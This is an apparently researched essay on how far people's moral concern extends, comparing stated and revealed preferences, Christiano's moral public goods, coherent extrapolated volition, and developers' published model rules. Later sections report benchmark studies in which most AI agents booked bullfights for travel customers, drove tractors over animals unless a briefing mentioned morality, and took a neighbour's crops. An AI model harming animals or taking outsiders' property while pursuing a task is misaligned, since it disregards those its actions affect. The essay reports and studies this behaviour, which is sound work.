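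The total is useful for comparing people, but it isn't a welfare weight. Putting one being in the inner circle and another on the fringes doesn't mean that the first counts three times as much. Two people can also both score 50 when one includes foreigners and criminals and the other includes whales and forests. Respondents can put as many entities as they like in the inner circle, so they can place both a sister and a cow there without deciding which matters more.

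Waytz and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological Differences in the Expanse of the Moral Circle*, studied how people's moral concern varies with their politics. American liberals expressed more concern than conservatives did for friends relative to family, and for the world relative to the nation, according to the summary in *Moral Universalism and the Structure of Ideology* (Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann, 2019). Waytz and colleagues found a similar difference in concern for animals and other non-humans relative to humans.

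The paper's best-known picture, a pair of heat maps laid over a set of rings, shows how far people's moral concern extends, but not how much of it each ring receives. The innermost ring stands for immediate family, and the outer ones for animals, plants and eventually everything that exists. The researchers asked people to click on the furthest ring that their concern reached, and told them that each ring included all those inside it, so someone who clicked near the edge was including her family too. Liberals' clicks cluster near the edge and conservatives' near the centre. The picture has spread online, where people often misread it as proof that liberals care more about trees or rocks than about their own families.

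Researchers on speciesism ask people to choose between humans and animals, which these scales do not do. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021, *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*) asked adults and children aged five to nine whom to save when they could not save everyone. Almost all the adults chose one human over 100 dogs or 100 pigs. The children often chose several dogs over one human, and most chose ten pigs over one human.

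If we read these choices as weights, nearly every adult valued a dog's life at less than 1/100 of a human's, while most children valued a pig's at more than 1/10. The adults' answers are consistent with the vaccine survey, in which the recommended value of a dog's life was about a thousandth of the usual figure for an American's. The children's answers suggest that people learn as they grow up to rank humans so far above animals, although young children may also understand less about death and what a human life involves.

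*Humans First* (Caviola and colleagues, 2022) tested whether adults prioritize humans because of their intelligence rather than their species. It described animals whose mental abilities equalled or exceeded those of the humans in the same dilemma. Most participants still prioritized the humans. Participants also gave more weight to individuals with greater mental abilities, but this could not explain all of their preference for humans.

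Few people give animals no moral weight. When Fabre and colleagues asked which group people defend when they vote, 20 percent chose "sentient beings (humans and animals)", far more than the 5 percent of American adults who call themselves vegetarian or vegan. Another 22 percent chose humans in general, and 33 percent chose their fellow citizens or Europeans. But the first answer groups animals with humans, so a voter could choose it and still save one human rather than 100 pigs.

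### Answers that cost nothing

Hypothetical questions work best for comparing recipients. Cappelen and colleagues cite a review of many cooperation experiments, in which people favoured their own group about as much when the stakes were imaginary as when they were real. People also favoured their own group in the real-money games described earlier. When researchers checked the splitting questions in the United States, people who divided imaginary money more equally also divided real money more equally, and they gave less to local charities and more to national and international ones.

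Surveys are much less reliable at measuring how much people would give up. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) reproduces an early 2026 survey by Banerjee and colleagues of people in nine OECD countries. In that survey, 73.5 percent supported spending 0.5 percent of national income on reducing poverty, and 59.5 percent said they would donate 0.5 percent of their own income. The paper estimates that 0.47 percent of the OECD countries' combined income would be enough to reduce extreme poverty to 1 percent of the world's population.

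If the 59.5 percent kept their word and had average incomes, their gifts alone would equal about 0.3 percent of total household income each year. All American gifts to international charities come to about 0.1 percent of national income. Some respondents may have meant only that they would pay if everyone else did.

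## Why actions and professed concern disagree, and which should count

Aid budgets and egg purchases imply that people give foreigners and hens very little weight. Yet people in experiments give almost half of a small windfall to a foreigner they don't know, voters ban the same kinds of eggs they buy, and Americans tell pollsters that aid should be a tenth of the federal budget. Either some of these findings are misleading or they measure different things.

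### Moral public goods

Free riding can reconcile some of people's actions with their professed concern. In *Moral public goods*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2020) applies the economics of shared goods, such as clean air, to outcomes that many people want for moral reasons. Like the thirty donor countries without a treaty, people may care enough to join a collective effort but not enough to act alone.

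Christiano gives the example of a billion rich people and a billion poor people. Each rich person cares five times as much about herself as about all the poor put together, and a dollar does 100 times as much good for a poor person as for a rich one. Her weight on any one poor person is therefore one five-billionth. If she gives away a dollar alone, she loses 1 unit of welfare and a poor person gains 100, which she values at

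100 × 1/5,000,000,000 = 1/50,000,000.

She keeps the dollar. If a tax takes a dollar from every rich person, she still loses only 1 unit, but the poor gain 100 billion, which she values at

100 × 1,000,000,000 × 1/5,000,000,000 = 20.

So nobody gives voluntarily, but everybody supports the tax. As the tax rises, incomes move closer together and each extra dollar transferred does less good. The rich stop supporting increases when a dollar does only 5 times as much for the poor as for them, because each rich person then values the poor's gain only as much as the dollar they give up. On the logarithmic curve, if the rich start with $50,000 a year and the poor with $500, support for increases ends at a tax of about 16 percent. That would leave them with roughly $42,100 and $8,400, if all the money arrived and nobody worked less.

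Concern for other taxpayers makes little difference. If a rich person gives each of them the same tiny weight she gives a poor person, their combined loss adds only 0.2 to her cost, so she wants the tax to stop rising at a ratio of 6 instead of 5.

In this example, a weight of one five-billionth is enough for unanimous support of a 16 percent tax. An observer who saw only the donations would conclude that the rich don't care about the poor at all, but might think they care a great deal after seeing only the votes. Similarly, most Americans say in a survey that they would accept a global climate scheme that costs them money, but they may still care very little about any single recipient.

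The theory does not explain why people share money in experiments or donate to charity, because someone with such a low weight would do neither. Christiano sees a wider problem with describing people by fixed weights. If people care about themselves more than ten million times as much as about a stranger, almost any donation is absurd. If the ratio is smaller, everyone else together matters to them over a hundred times as much as they do themselves, and they should gladly give up their whole future to make everyone else's life a little better. Christiano thinks people contribute to ending poverty much as they contribute to a local park, even though their own gift barely changes the result. If so, the stopping rule describes most donors poorly.

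### If people cared, would governments have made a deal?

Critics of the theory point out that governments coordinate on pollution, infectious disease and weapons, but have no binding agreement on aid. The United States gives far more aid on its own than through bodies such as the World Bank, whose members negotiate their contributions. Perhaps few voters care much about poverty abroad. Or perhaps they support aid to look good, which a treaty would undermine because people get little credit for payments they have to make.

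Christiano replied that international coordination is generally weak, so its absence is weak evidence about concern for the poor. Climate agreements have no more enforcement than the 0.7 percent aid target. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, brought such large gains that the United States could almost have justified acting alone. Copyright treaties resemble trade, because two countries can both gain by protecting each other's authors. But he conceded that the main reason aid falls so far short of what an impartial donor would give is that people don't care very much.

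America's size makes that concession hard to avoid. Suppose 200 million of the billion rich people in the example are Americans, and they can tax only themselves.

| Who gives a dollar each | Cost to one rich person | Value to her of the poor's gain | Ratio at which she wants to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| She alone | 1 | 1/50 million | 5 billion |
| 200 million Americans | 1 | 4 | 25 |
| All billion rich people | 1 | 20 | 5 |

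Assuming the same incomes as before, Americans with these preferences would vote to send an eighth of their income abroad even if no other country gave anything. Actual American aid is about a thousandth of national income, so free riding between countries can't be the main reason it is so low.

Distrust could explain the disagreement. If the Americans in the example expected only a tenth of the money to arrive, the 4 in the table would fall to 0.4, and they would oppose even the first dollar.

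The desire to look good to others probably explains less. Support for the climate scheme was about the same when researchers hid individual answers, and nearly all the American students in one experiment gave something even when hidden behind a screen. But people may also give in order to think well of themselves, and hiding their choices doesn't remove that motive.

### Mistakes, weakness of will and cheap talk

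A false belief can make a caring person behave like an indifferent one. To tell them apart, researchers can correct the belief and see whose behavior changes. A donor who objects only to waste should give more once she has proof that the money arrives, but someone who doesn't care would not. Many Americans stopped saying that aid was too high when pollsters told them its true share of the budget, so at least some of the opposition came from a mistaken belief about how much is spent. Only their stated opinions changed, though, and the evidence would be more convincing if they had also given money.

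Some shoppers think that one buyer changes nothing, so testing their concern for animals requires a choice whose effect is certain. In the mouse experiment the effect was certain, and just over half of the people who decided alone gave up the money to save the mouse. Some apparent indifference to farmed animals is therefore probably doubt about making a difference. But many people chose caged eggs even when the source was obvious, and some preferred not to see how farms house sows.

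*The hidden complexity of "moral circles"*, an essay on what it means to include animals in one's moral concern, describes three hypothetical people. John is vegan only because he thinks cruelty to animals encourages cruelty to people. Susan cares about animals but supports factory farming because she believes that any life is better than none. Mary thinks that animals matter but finds it too much effort to change her diet. Someone who looked only at their shopping would wrongly conclude that John cares about animals and the two women don't. Correcting Susan's factual beliefs might not make her choices a better guide to her concern, because her mistake, if it is one, is about what makes a life worth living.

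Mary may suffer from weakness of will, acting against her own judgement of what is best. One test is to let her commit in advance. If she wants to eat less meat but gives in at the counter, she should welcome the chance to order next month's meals today, with no changes allowed later. An indifferent person has no reason to accept that restriction. If Mary refuses it too, her complaint about effort probably means that animals matter less to her than convenience does. Changing the default would be a poorer test, because people stick with defaults out of inertia, whether or not they care about them.

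If people profess concern only because saying so commits them to nothing, then their purchases, not their survey answers, show how much they care. Researchers can test this by making answers binding, for example by promising to carry out one answer in every hundred. Someone indifferent to the recipients can say yes to a hypothetical donation but has a reason to say no to a real one. The existing evidence suggests that people's answers are less accurate about how much they would give, which they exaggerate, than about whom they favour. In one survey, nearly 60 percent said they would donate half a percent of their income to reduce poverty, far more than people actually give.

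### What an agent should follow

What an AI agent should do for its principal depends on why she gives less than her professed concern suggests, and her bank statements might not show the reason. If she is free riding, the agent could look for others willing to give if she does. If she is misinformed, it could correct her, and if she is weak-willed, it could help her commit to giving. If she professed concern only to be polite to a pollster, it should not donate her money.

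The best argument for following people's choices is that choosing means giving something up, so people can't claim more concern than they are willing to make sacrifices for. Choices are also easy to learn from. Ellis and Huang asked 267 Americans to choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent. An agent that saw the choices correctly predicted 74 percent of the participants' later decisions, compared with 71 percent for one that saw the instructions. The gap was small and nearly disappeared when an AI wrote the instructions, and the lotteries affected only the person choosing.

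The main objection is that a choice someone makes alone doesn't show what she would want everyone to do together. In Christiano's example, an agent that inferred a rich person's politics from her donations would campaign against a tax she supports. Choices are also ambiguous. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite work showing that the same behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and errors, so even the simplest explanation of it may be badly wrong. Their partial remedy is to assume that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, and to give more weight to decisions they have thought about for longer. An agent would then learn more from a considered vote than from a hurried trip to the supermarket.

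Purchases also give the rich more influence, and animals and people not yet born have no money to spend. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to help people flourish, warns that AI systems will by default serve whichever preferences are easiest to read or have the most economic power behind them.

Stated preferences can cover things people can't buy, such as a world without battery cages or a stable climate in 2126. But people give up nothing by stating them. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes stated preferences as tending to reflect ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers, while choices reflect trade-offs. Answers also depend on how the question is worded, perhaps because many people have no settled view until someone asks. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people form their preferences in new situations by reflecting,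 and that asking them to think about trade-offs produces more stable answers.

Developers can't avoid choosing whether an AI gives more weight to what people say or to what they do. Ellis and Huang found that when written instructions and past choices pointed to different decisions, Anthropic's Claude was more likely than OpenAI's GPT to follow the instructions.

An agent that follows its principal's reflective preferences won't copy her false beliefs about aid or her habit of not looking at farms. But nobody can observe these preferences, and it is hard to choose when reflection should end. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging an outcome by the preferences someone has at the end of a period, and acknowledges that the verdict depends on how long the period is. In the survey about saving lives, parents with children at home gave less weight than others to lives in the distant future.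 A woman might therefore endorse a large gift to future generations at 25, regret it at 35 and endorse it again at 60, without being misinformed at any age. More generally, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that more information can settle disagreements caused by ignorance, but not those caused by a real change in a person's values.

In everyday matters, an agent can mostly ask people what they want instead of guessing. It can tell a shopper what the extra dollar does for hens, ask whether she wants to spend it, and do as she says. This fails when the decision is too large or complicated for her to follow, and the best-known proposal for using reflective preferences deals with that case.

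### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal to give an AI far more intelligent than any human. In his first example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his volition, which is Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would want if he knew the truth.

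The proposal, usually shortened to CEV, does the same for humanity. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his wish to be a better person would lead him to reject the murder, then killing Steve is not part of his volition.

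Yudkowsky names three things that should make the AI more cautious. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now. A strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky warns people against using the same method on their friends. He says they should go no further than what the friend would readily agree to, because humans are too unreliable and too inclined to control other people's lives.

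CEV treats the three groups of outsiders differently. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later description of the idea, limits CEV to the wishes of currently existing humans. An Ethiopian would have her own say, so she would no longer depend on how much Americans care about her. Animals and people not yet born would still depend entirely on the concern of those alive now. The 2004 version lets the majority of extrapolated humans decide even whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

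Yudkowsky saw a real danger in this. If only 20 percent of people turned out to care about kindness after extrapolation, the other 80 percent might let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent minds, because the rule would not hurt the people voting for it. But he thought programmers would defeat the procedure's purpose if they adjusted it until they liked the answer. They could still refuse to run it, or appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the outcome.

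### Giving animals a say

Some supporters of animals want to extend CEV to all beings that can feel, including any digital minds that can. They compare the human-only version to one that extrapolates only men's wishes, or only those of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Women would have good reason to object to a men-only version even if men might, after enough reflection, care as much about women as about themselves, because women would be relying on a guess. Animals are in a worse position, since humans already kill them in huge numbers for food. The stakes may also become much higher, because a civilisation with such an AI could spread wild animals to other planets or run simulations containing minds that suffer.

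It is unclear what extrapolating a hen's wishes would involve, because she doesn't wish to be better than she is and has no opinion about how an AI should interpret her. Yudkowsky raised a similar problem with infants, whose extrapolated wishes might not include growing into ordinary adults. The AI could instead weigh animals' interests directly, but its designers would then have to decide how to measure those interests and compare them with ours, and CEV tries to leave such moral questions open.

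Defenders of the human-only version also argue on political grounds that rivals might accept a rule as simple as an equal say for every living person. If animals get a say, others may demand one for forests, ancestors or God, and people who can't agree may race to build the AI first. People who care about animals could still use their own share of influence to protect them, which might achieve a lot if most others don't care much either way.

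Critics reply that powerful people would probably get more than an equal share in any real negotiation. Even if the rule did prevent a fight among humans, that would give humans a reason to accept it but wouldn't make it fair to animals, who can't threaten anyone.

### Whether reflection widens the moral circle

The dispute would matter less if people who thought long enough came to care about all sentient beings. There is some reason to expect them to move in that direction. People attribute less of a mind to animals they are about to eat, and correcting this self-serving error should increase their concern. They might also care more if they learned the facts about farming that they now avoid.

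But correcting factual mistakes may not be enough to make people impartial. In studies, most adults put humans first even when the animals had equal or greater mental abilities, and asking people to do what was morally right barely reduced their favouritism towards those closer to them. Participants thought for minutes rather than years, so these studies are weak evidence about CEV, but they don't suggest that a little reflection would make people impartial.

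Reflection could also lead different people to different conclusions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) doubts that humanity has a single hidden goal for an AI to discover, because each of us keeps the detailed morality of our own culture. Concern has not always widened, either. *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* notes that people in many regions now care less about the dead, especially their own ancestors, than earlier generations did. The essay tentatively expects moral views to track the real interests of others better over time, if people are motivated to understand those interests and no AI or government fixes today's values in place. It also suggests that an AI built on extrapolated volition would depend more on how people wish they behaved than on how they behave, in which case Mary's opinion of animals would matter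 more than her diet.

*CEV*, a utilitarian critique of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), asks why we should assume that extrapolation would solve problems such as wild animal suffering. Its author worries about the results CEV might produce and thinks it will almost certainly never happen, but accepts it as a compromise because cooperation means not getting everything one wants.

*Position* objects that CEV still makes right and wrong depend on what people would want. It proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which almost any set of goals requires and no extrapolated wish could override. Such a floor would prevent an AI from lying about how hens live, but the AI could still buy their eggs.

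### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences of any kind are the right target. They argue that people construct preferences from more basic values and reasons, and sometimes can't rank two options at all. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom might find neither option better, but not find them equally good either. This is also a problem for welfare weights, because the formula requires everyone to have an exchange rate between her own welfare and other people's. If a shopper can't say how many better years for hens are worth a holiday, there may be no such number for an agent to find.

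They also object to adding up everyone's preferences and giving the total to one powerful AI. Comparing welfare across people requires moral judgements that the preferences don't supply. No developer able to build such a system would have the incentive to make it impartial, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its role and that everyone with a stake in the system has agreed on. A good assistant would learn its user's preferences but also respect other people's, and might refuse a request to harm them. The researchers think much of today's training already works roughly like this, because the people who rate an AI's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they personally like them.

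Such standards could protect outsiders even when the user gives them no weight. But refusing to harm strangers does much less for them than helping would, and animals and people not yet born can't help negotiate the standards. A rule against harming others would stop an assistant from helping someone poison a neighbour's dog. It would stop the assistant from ordering caged eggs only if the people who agreed on the rule cared enough about hens.

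## How current AI systems treat those they do not serve

Anthropic and OpenAI publish standards that give outsiders some protection whatever the user wants, and train their models to follow them. But when researchers give AI agents an ordinary task that can harm animals, most models reliably avoid the harm only if they are told that morality or animal welfare matters.

### The developers' rules

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to follow its principals' instructions and also to give weight to other people's interests. The constitution offers rules of thumb for weighing helpfulness against other values, so Claude has to use its judgement when an instruction would hurt an outsider. It covers Anthropic's general-access models, and Anthropic notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

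OpenAI relies more on a fixed order of authority. The company updated its rules on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises them around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

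When an instruction conflicts with these values, the outcome depends on which rule ranks higher. Nobody can override the "root" rules at the top. OpenAI's other rules rank next, followed by the instructions of the developer who built the product and then the user's. In the previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), most root rules forbade a model to contribute to catastrophes, cause direct physical harm to people, break the law or undermine the order of authority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, though the new version puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on privacy and the law.

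Prohibitions like these protect foreigners from violence as much as compatriots, and the rule against catastrophes also benefits people not yet born. None of them requires a model to help anyone. The 2025 summary of the root rules refers to physical harm to people, not animals, so the strongest protection it gives hens is the rule against breaking the law, which does not keep them out of cages where cages are legal.

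The October update also moved the instruction to control side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change, although the answer he got from a Claude model was that it made no practical difference. Under another passage, on reflective preferences, the model should consider what a user might want after learning more and may raise this with her, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as her decision. So a shopping assistant could mention the hens' welfare but should still buy caged eggs if she wanted them. In March 2026 OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own.

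### What models write about animals

Researchers began by studying what models write. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) warned that language models would learn the speciesism in human writing and pass it on. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) found that OpenAI's GPT models did not reject speciesist practices. Developers had trained them to avoid content that harms humans, but not content that harms animals. Adding an anti-speciesist instruction helped, and GPT-4 then gave more non-speciesist answers than speciesist ones.

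More recent models give less speciesist answers than people in some respects. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) found that models reliably recognised speciesist statements, but their answers still tended to place less value on animals, especially farmed ones, than on humans. However, the models scored lower than human participants on a standard questionnaire about speciesist attitudes. When a dilemma involved a human and an animal with equal mental abilities, the models tended to favour neither, whereas most adults in the studies described earlier put the human first.

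Several benchmarks now score such answers. AnimalHarmBench consists of questions about different kinds of harm to animals, and another AI model grades the replies. ANIMA, described in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), has 26 questions covering 13 aspects of moral reasoning, which the researchers put to each model 30 times. MANTA embeds the animal issue in an ordinary request, followed by three rounds of argument to test whether the model changes its position. All three measure only text, and the models, like survey respondents, give nothing up by answering.

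### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to get numerical weights out of a model by making it choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of lives in one country or another number elsewhere. Each outcome gets a score, with higher scores for the outcomes that the model chooses more often. The researchers then fit a curve for each country:

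score = a + b × log(number of lives).

The exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that scores the same as a given number in another. If two countries have the same b, one life in the second is worth

e^((a₂ − a₁) ÷ b)

lives in the first. (If b differs between them, the rate also depends on how many lives are at stake.) Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions, which lets them express every rate relative to a single country.

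By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. American aid budgets imply the opposite order, and players in experiments slightly favour their compatriots. GPT-4o's valuations were therefore not impartial, and they evidently weren't copied from its American users either.

The ranking of these exchange rates is more reliable than their size. If the gap between a₂ and a₁ is 0.2 and b is 1, a life in the second country is worth 1.2 lives in the first. If b is 0.1, because the model's choices depend little on the number of lives, the same gap makes it worth 7.4. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a weak preference combined with insensitivity to scale, which also affected the survey of dog owners.

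Critics also object that forced choices shift with the order and wording of the options. Asking each question in both orders corrects for order, because a model that always picks the first country will then pick each country half the time. Wording is harder to correct for, because there is no neutral way to phrase a choice between lives. A model may also be avoiding answers that look biased towards rich countries, in which case its choices would be weak evidence of how it would divide an aid budget.

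### Booking the bullfight

Tests of agents avoid some of these problems because they record what a model does while it works on another task. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, had ten models book outings for customers who never mentioned animals. One customer in Seville wanted an authentic local spectacle. The agent could choose from seven options, including a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and a flamenco show.

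The researchers wrote 13 such scenarios and made four versions of each, changing the prices, the ratings or the order of the options. Each model went through every version three times, making 156 bookings. An agent choosing at random would have avoided harm to animals 65 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 64.7 percent of the time, and the other nine models did significantly worse than chance. GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored lowest, at 19 percent.

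The scores below chance show that most models put the customer's apparent wishes ahead of the animals, not that they preferred cruelty. The harmful outing was always the closest match to the request, so an agent that tried only to please the customer would usually book it. Human travel agents might do the same, but the study has no human comparison.

The models avoided some activities involving animals much more often than others. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 percent of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1 percent of the time. They tended to avoid an activity more often when a larger share of the public discussion about it concerned animal welfare, although 13 scenarios are too few to establish this firmly. If the pattern is real, the models' choices reflect how much or how little the public cares about the animals involved.

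In a second round, the agent worked for a fictional travel company that favoured outings that were good for "the people, animals, and places" they affected. The share of harmless bookings rose for every model, by 17 to 77 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94 percent. But the agent was also serving the company, so the models were at least partly acting on its preferences, and the improvement is weak evidence that they had any concern of their own.

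### Two units of fuel or a pig

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models would give up fuel to spare an animal. Each of nine models directed two tractors harvesting corn in a simulated farm game. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it and lose no fuel, or swerve and usually lose two units. One briefing said that the team would be scored on its crops, its teamwork and its morality, without defining morality. The other left morality out. Neither mentioned how to treat animals, and both told the models to act as though the consequences were real.

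The table shows how often eight of the models drove over an animal that they met.

| Model | Morality in the briefing | No mention of morality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

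The ninth, Claude Sonnet 5, drove over 17.8 percent with the first briefing and has no comparable result for the second. The models avoided almost all the rocks, which would have damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls.

Swerving took two units of fuel, less than a tenth of the 21 to 26 units needed to fetch one crop from the team's own field, and no tractor ever ran out. GPT-5.6 Terra harvested more of its own crops than any other model while killing only three animals in 712 encounters. Sparing a pig when it takes so little fuel therefore implies only a small weight on the pig. Killing one is more informative, because a model that won't use spare fuel to avoid a pig either gives the pig almost no weight or isn't considering it at all.

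When the penalty for swerving rose to eight units, about a third of a trip, Terra still spared about 95 percent of animals. Sonnet 5 was more sensitive to the penalty, hitting 17 percent of animals when it was one unit and 38.7 percent when it was eight.

Small changes to the set-up mattered more than the price. Even when the briefing still mentioned morality, turning off Haiku 4.5's step-by-step reasoning raised its kill rate from 4.5 to 94.3 percent. The standard briefing also contained four bullet points on how the tractor worked. Without them, Gemini 2.5 Flash killed about 4 percent of animals instead of 39, and Sonnet 5 about 3 percent instead of 18. Filler text of the same length had no such effect. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the bullet points led the models to think like machine operators rather than moral agents. Companies that deploy agents fill their prompts with operating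 instructions, so a sentence about morality may have much less effect in those prompts than it did in the best runs of this game.

The models may have spared some animals partly because doing so served the farmer's interests. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points, and boars more often than pigs. Farm animals, unlike boars, are valuable to the family that the agent works for. GPT-5.6 Sol also steered clear of 99 percent of the hay bales, and its stated reason was to avoid damaging them. Models show the opposite bias in written answers, where they tend to justify harm to farmed animals but refuse to justify harm to other animals.

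The game also had a human outsider, a neighbour with five crops. Every model took some of his crops under both briefings, and mentioning morality made no significant difference. The likely reason is that the models were asked about each animal but never about whether taking the neighbour's corn was acceptable. An agent at work will meet many more harms that nobody points out than harms it is asked about.

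Noticing a harm and giving something up to avoid one also seem to be different abilities. Of the four models tested on both tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at booking harmless outings and worst at sparing animals on the farm. A good score on one test is therefore weak evidence of good behavior on another task.

### Concern that a developer can change

Every model in the travel test received the same requests, but Claude Opus 4.8 made harmless bookings more than three times as often as GPT-5.5. Customers' preferences can't explain that difference, so it must come from how the companies built and trained their models. It might reflect concern for animals, or only a weaker tendency to pick the closest match.

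Developers can probably instil such concern more reliably than they do now. Brazilek and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which training a model on conversations did not reliably carry over to unfamiliar situations, while training it on specially written documents improved its behaviour both in conversation and as an agent. A company that wanted its shopping agent to consider hens could try training it on such documents, whether or not customers had asked for an agent that does so.

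A company could also change its rules. OpenAI's October update cut back a section called "love humanity" as part of what the company described as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style and said he would have given the section more authority. A hen or a child born in 2150 cannot complain or switch to a competitor when a company rewrites its rules, as users can. Regulators could limit the companies' discretion. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists risks to non-human welfare among the systemic risks, but it doesn't require developers to run any particular test for them.

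## What an AI serving these preferences would do for everyone else

Barnett (2023), in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, predicts that an AI that does what its principals want, with no rules from its developer about third parties, would mostly make people richer. They would spend the new wealth much as they spend what they have now, on themselves, their families and their friends.

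His evidence is a chart of American household spending in 2019, in which gifts and charity took up 3.1 percent. The share has since fallen a little. In 2025 the average household spent $2,237 on cash contributions, which was 2.7 percent of its $81,905 in total spending and 2.0 percent of its income before tax, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026). The share was 2.9 percent in 2024 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025), though such a small change may be chance.

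Even 2.7 percent overstates what households give to strangers, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Glossary* includes alimony, child support, money for students living away from home and gifts to political organisations in the category. But the survey probably misses some very large donations. At $2,237 per household, 138 million households would give $309 billion, which is less than the $394 billion that Giving USA attributes to living individuals for charity alone. Correcting both problems would still leave strangers with a small share of what people spend.

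Developers could build an AI that works for everybody's benefit, but Barnett doubts that many people would buy one. Employers want workers who work for them, and customers will want the same from an AI. An aligned AI might still follow the law and common moral norms, but selfish people obey the law too, and the norms come from people who are mostly selfish. In countries where most people eat meat, for example, the law allows slaughterhouses.

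Barnett thinks that if everyone is rich, spending money on themselves may be no worse than spending it on each other. Selfishness becomes a problem when some of those affected have no money. Animals are his main example, and a more speculative one is AI systems that can suffer. If suffering made them more productive or cheaper to train, their owners would have a reason to allow it, which he considers at least somewhat likely. He concludes that the moral value of aligning AI is uncertain and possibly negative, although people might find the preferences of unaligned AI even worse.

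### Whether selfish wants run out

In a comment on the post, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked what selfish consumption would look like a million years from now. Dai expected that people would satisfy their selfish desires fairly easily once they were much richer, and that moral aims would come to dominate spending. Moral aims can absorb far more money because there is always another life to improve. Barnett replied that it is very unclear whether people can ever satisfy their selfish desires. People today are much richer than their ancestors, but they don't obviously give away a larger fraction of their income.

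Suppose the value a woman gets from her own consumption follows a logarithmic curve, so that another dollar spent on herself is worth 1 divided by the number of dollars she already spends on herself. A dollar spent on moral aims is always worth one-millionth of a unit to her. She keeps $1 million, where the two values are equal, and gives away everything above it. With an income of $2 million she gives half, and with $100 million she gives 99 percent.

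Now suppose she also has a selfish want, such as owning as much land as possible, and each dollar she spends on it is worth two-millionths of a unit, no matter how much she has already spent. She spends $500,000 on ordinary consumption and the rest on land, and she never gives anything, however rich she becomes.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that people might collect galaxies the way some now collect stamps. It also points out that billionaires give only a slightly larger fraction of their wealth to charity than the middle class does.

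Spending surveys offer Dai some support. The highest-income fifth of American households earn 6.2 times as much as the second-poorest fifth but spend only 3.1 times as much. Ordinary consumption therefore grows more slowly than income, although some of the difference goes on taxes, and people may be saving to spend on themselves later. The evidence on donations favours Barnett, because the share that people give stays flat or rises only slightly with wealth. But nobody has observed incomes as large as those Dai has in mind, so this evidence is a better guide to a tenfold increase in wealth than to a millionfold one.

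Dai worried more about mistakes, including wars and races that use up resources and leave little for anyone, than about selfishness. Barnett thought that outcome unlikely, because competition has so far tended to increase total consumption. A critic of Barnett's later post, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argued that the value of the future won't come from incidental consumption. If that is right, the future's value depends heavily on the small part of their spending that people deliberately direct at moral aims, and on whether they can pool it.

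### Ten billion people and a shared good

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) explains how mostly selfish people could spend almost everything on a moral aim. It develops Christiano's idea that people may gladly pay for such an aim together when none of them would pay alone. Milton Friedman made the same point about poverty relief in 1962.

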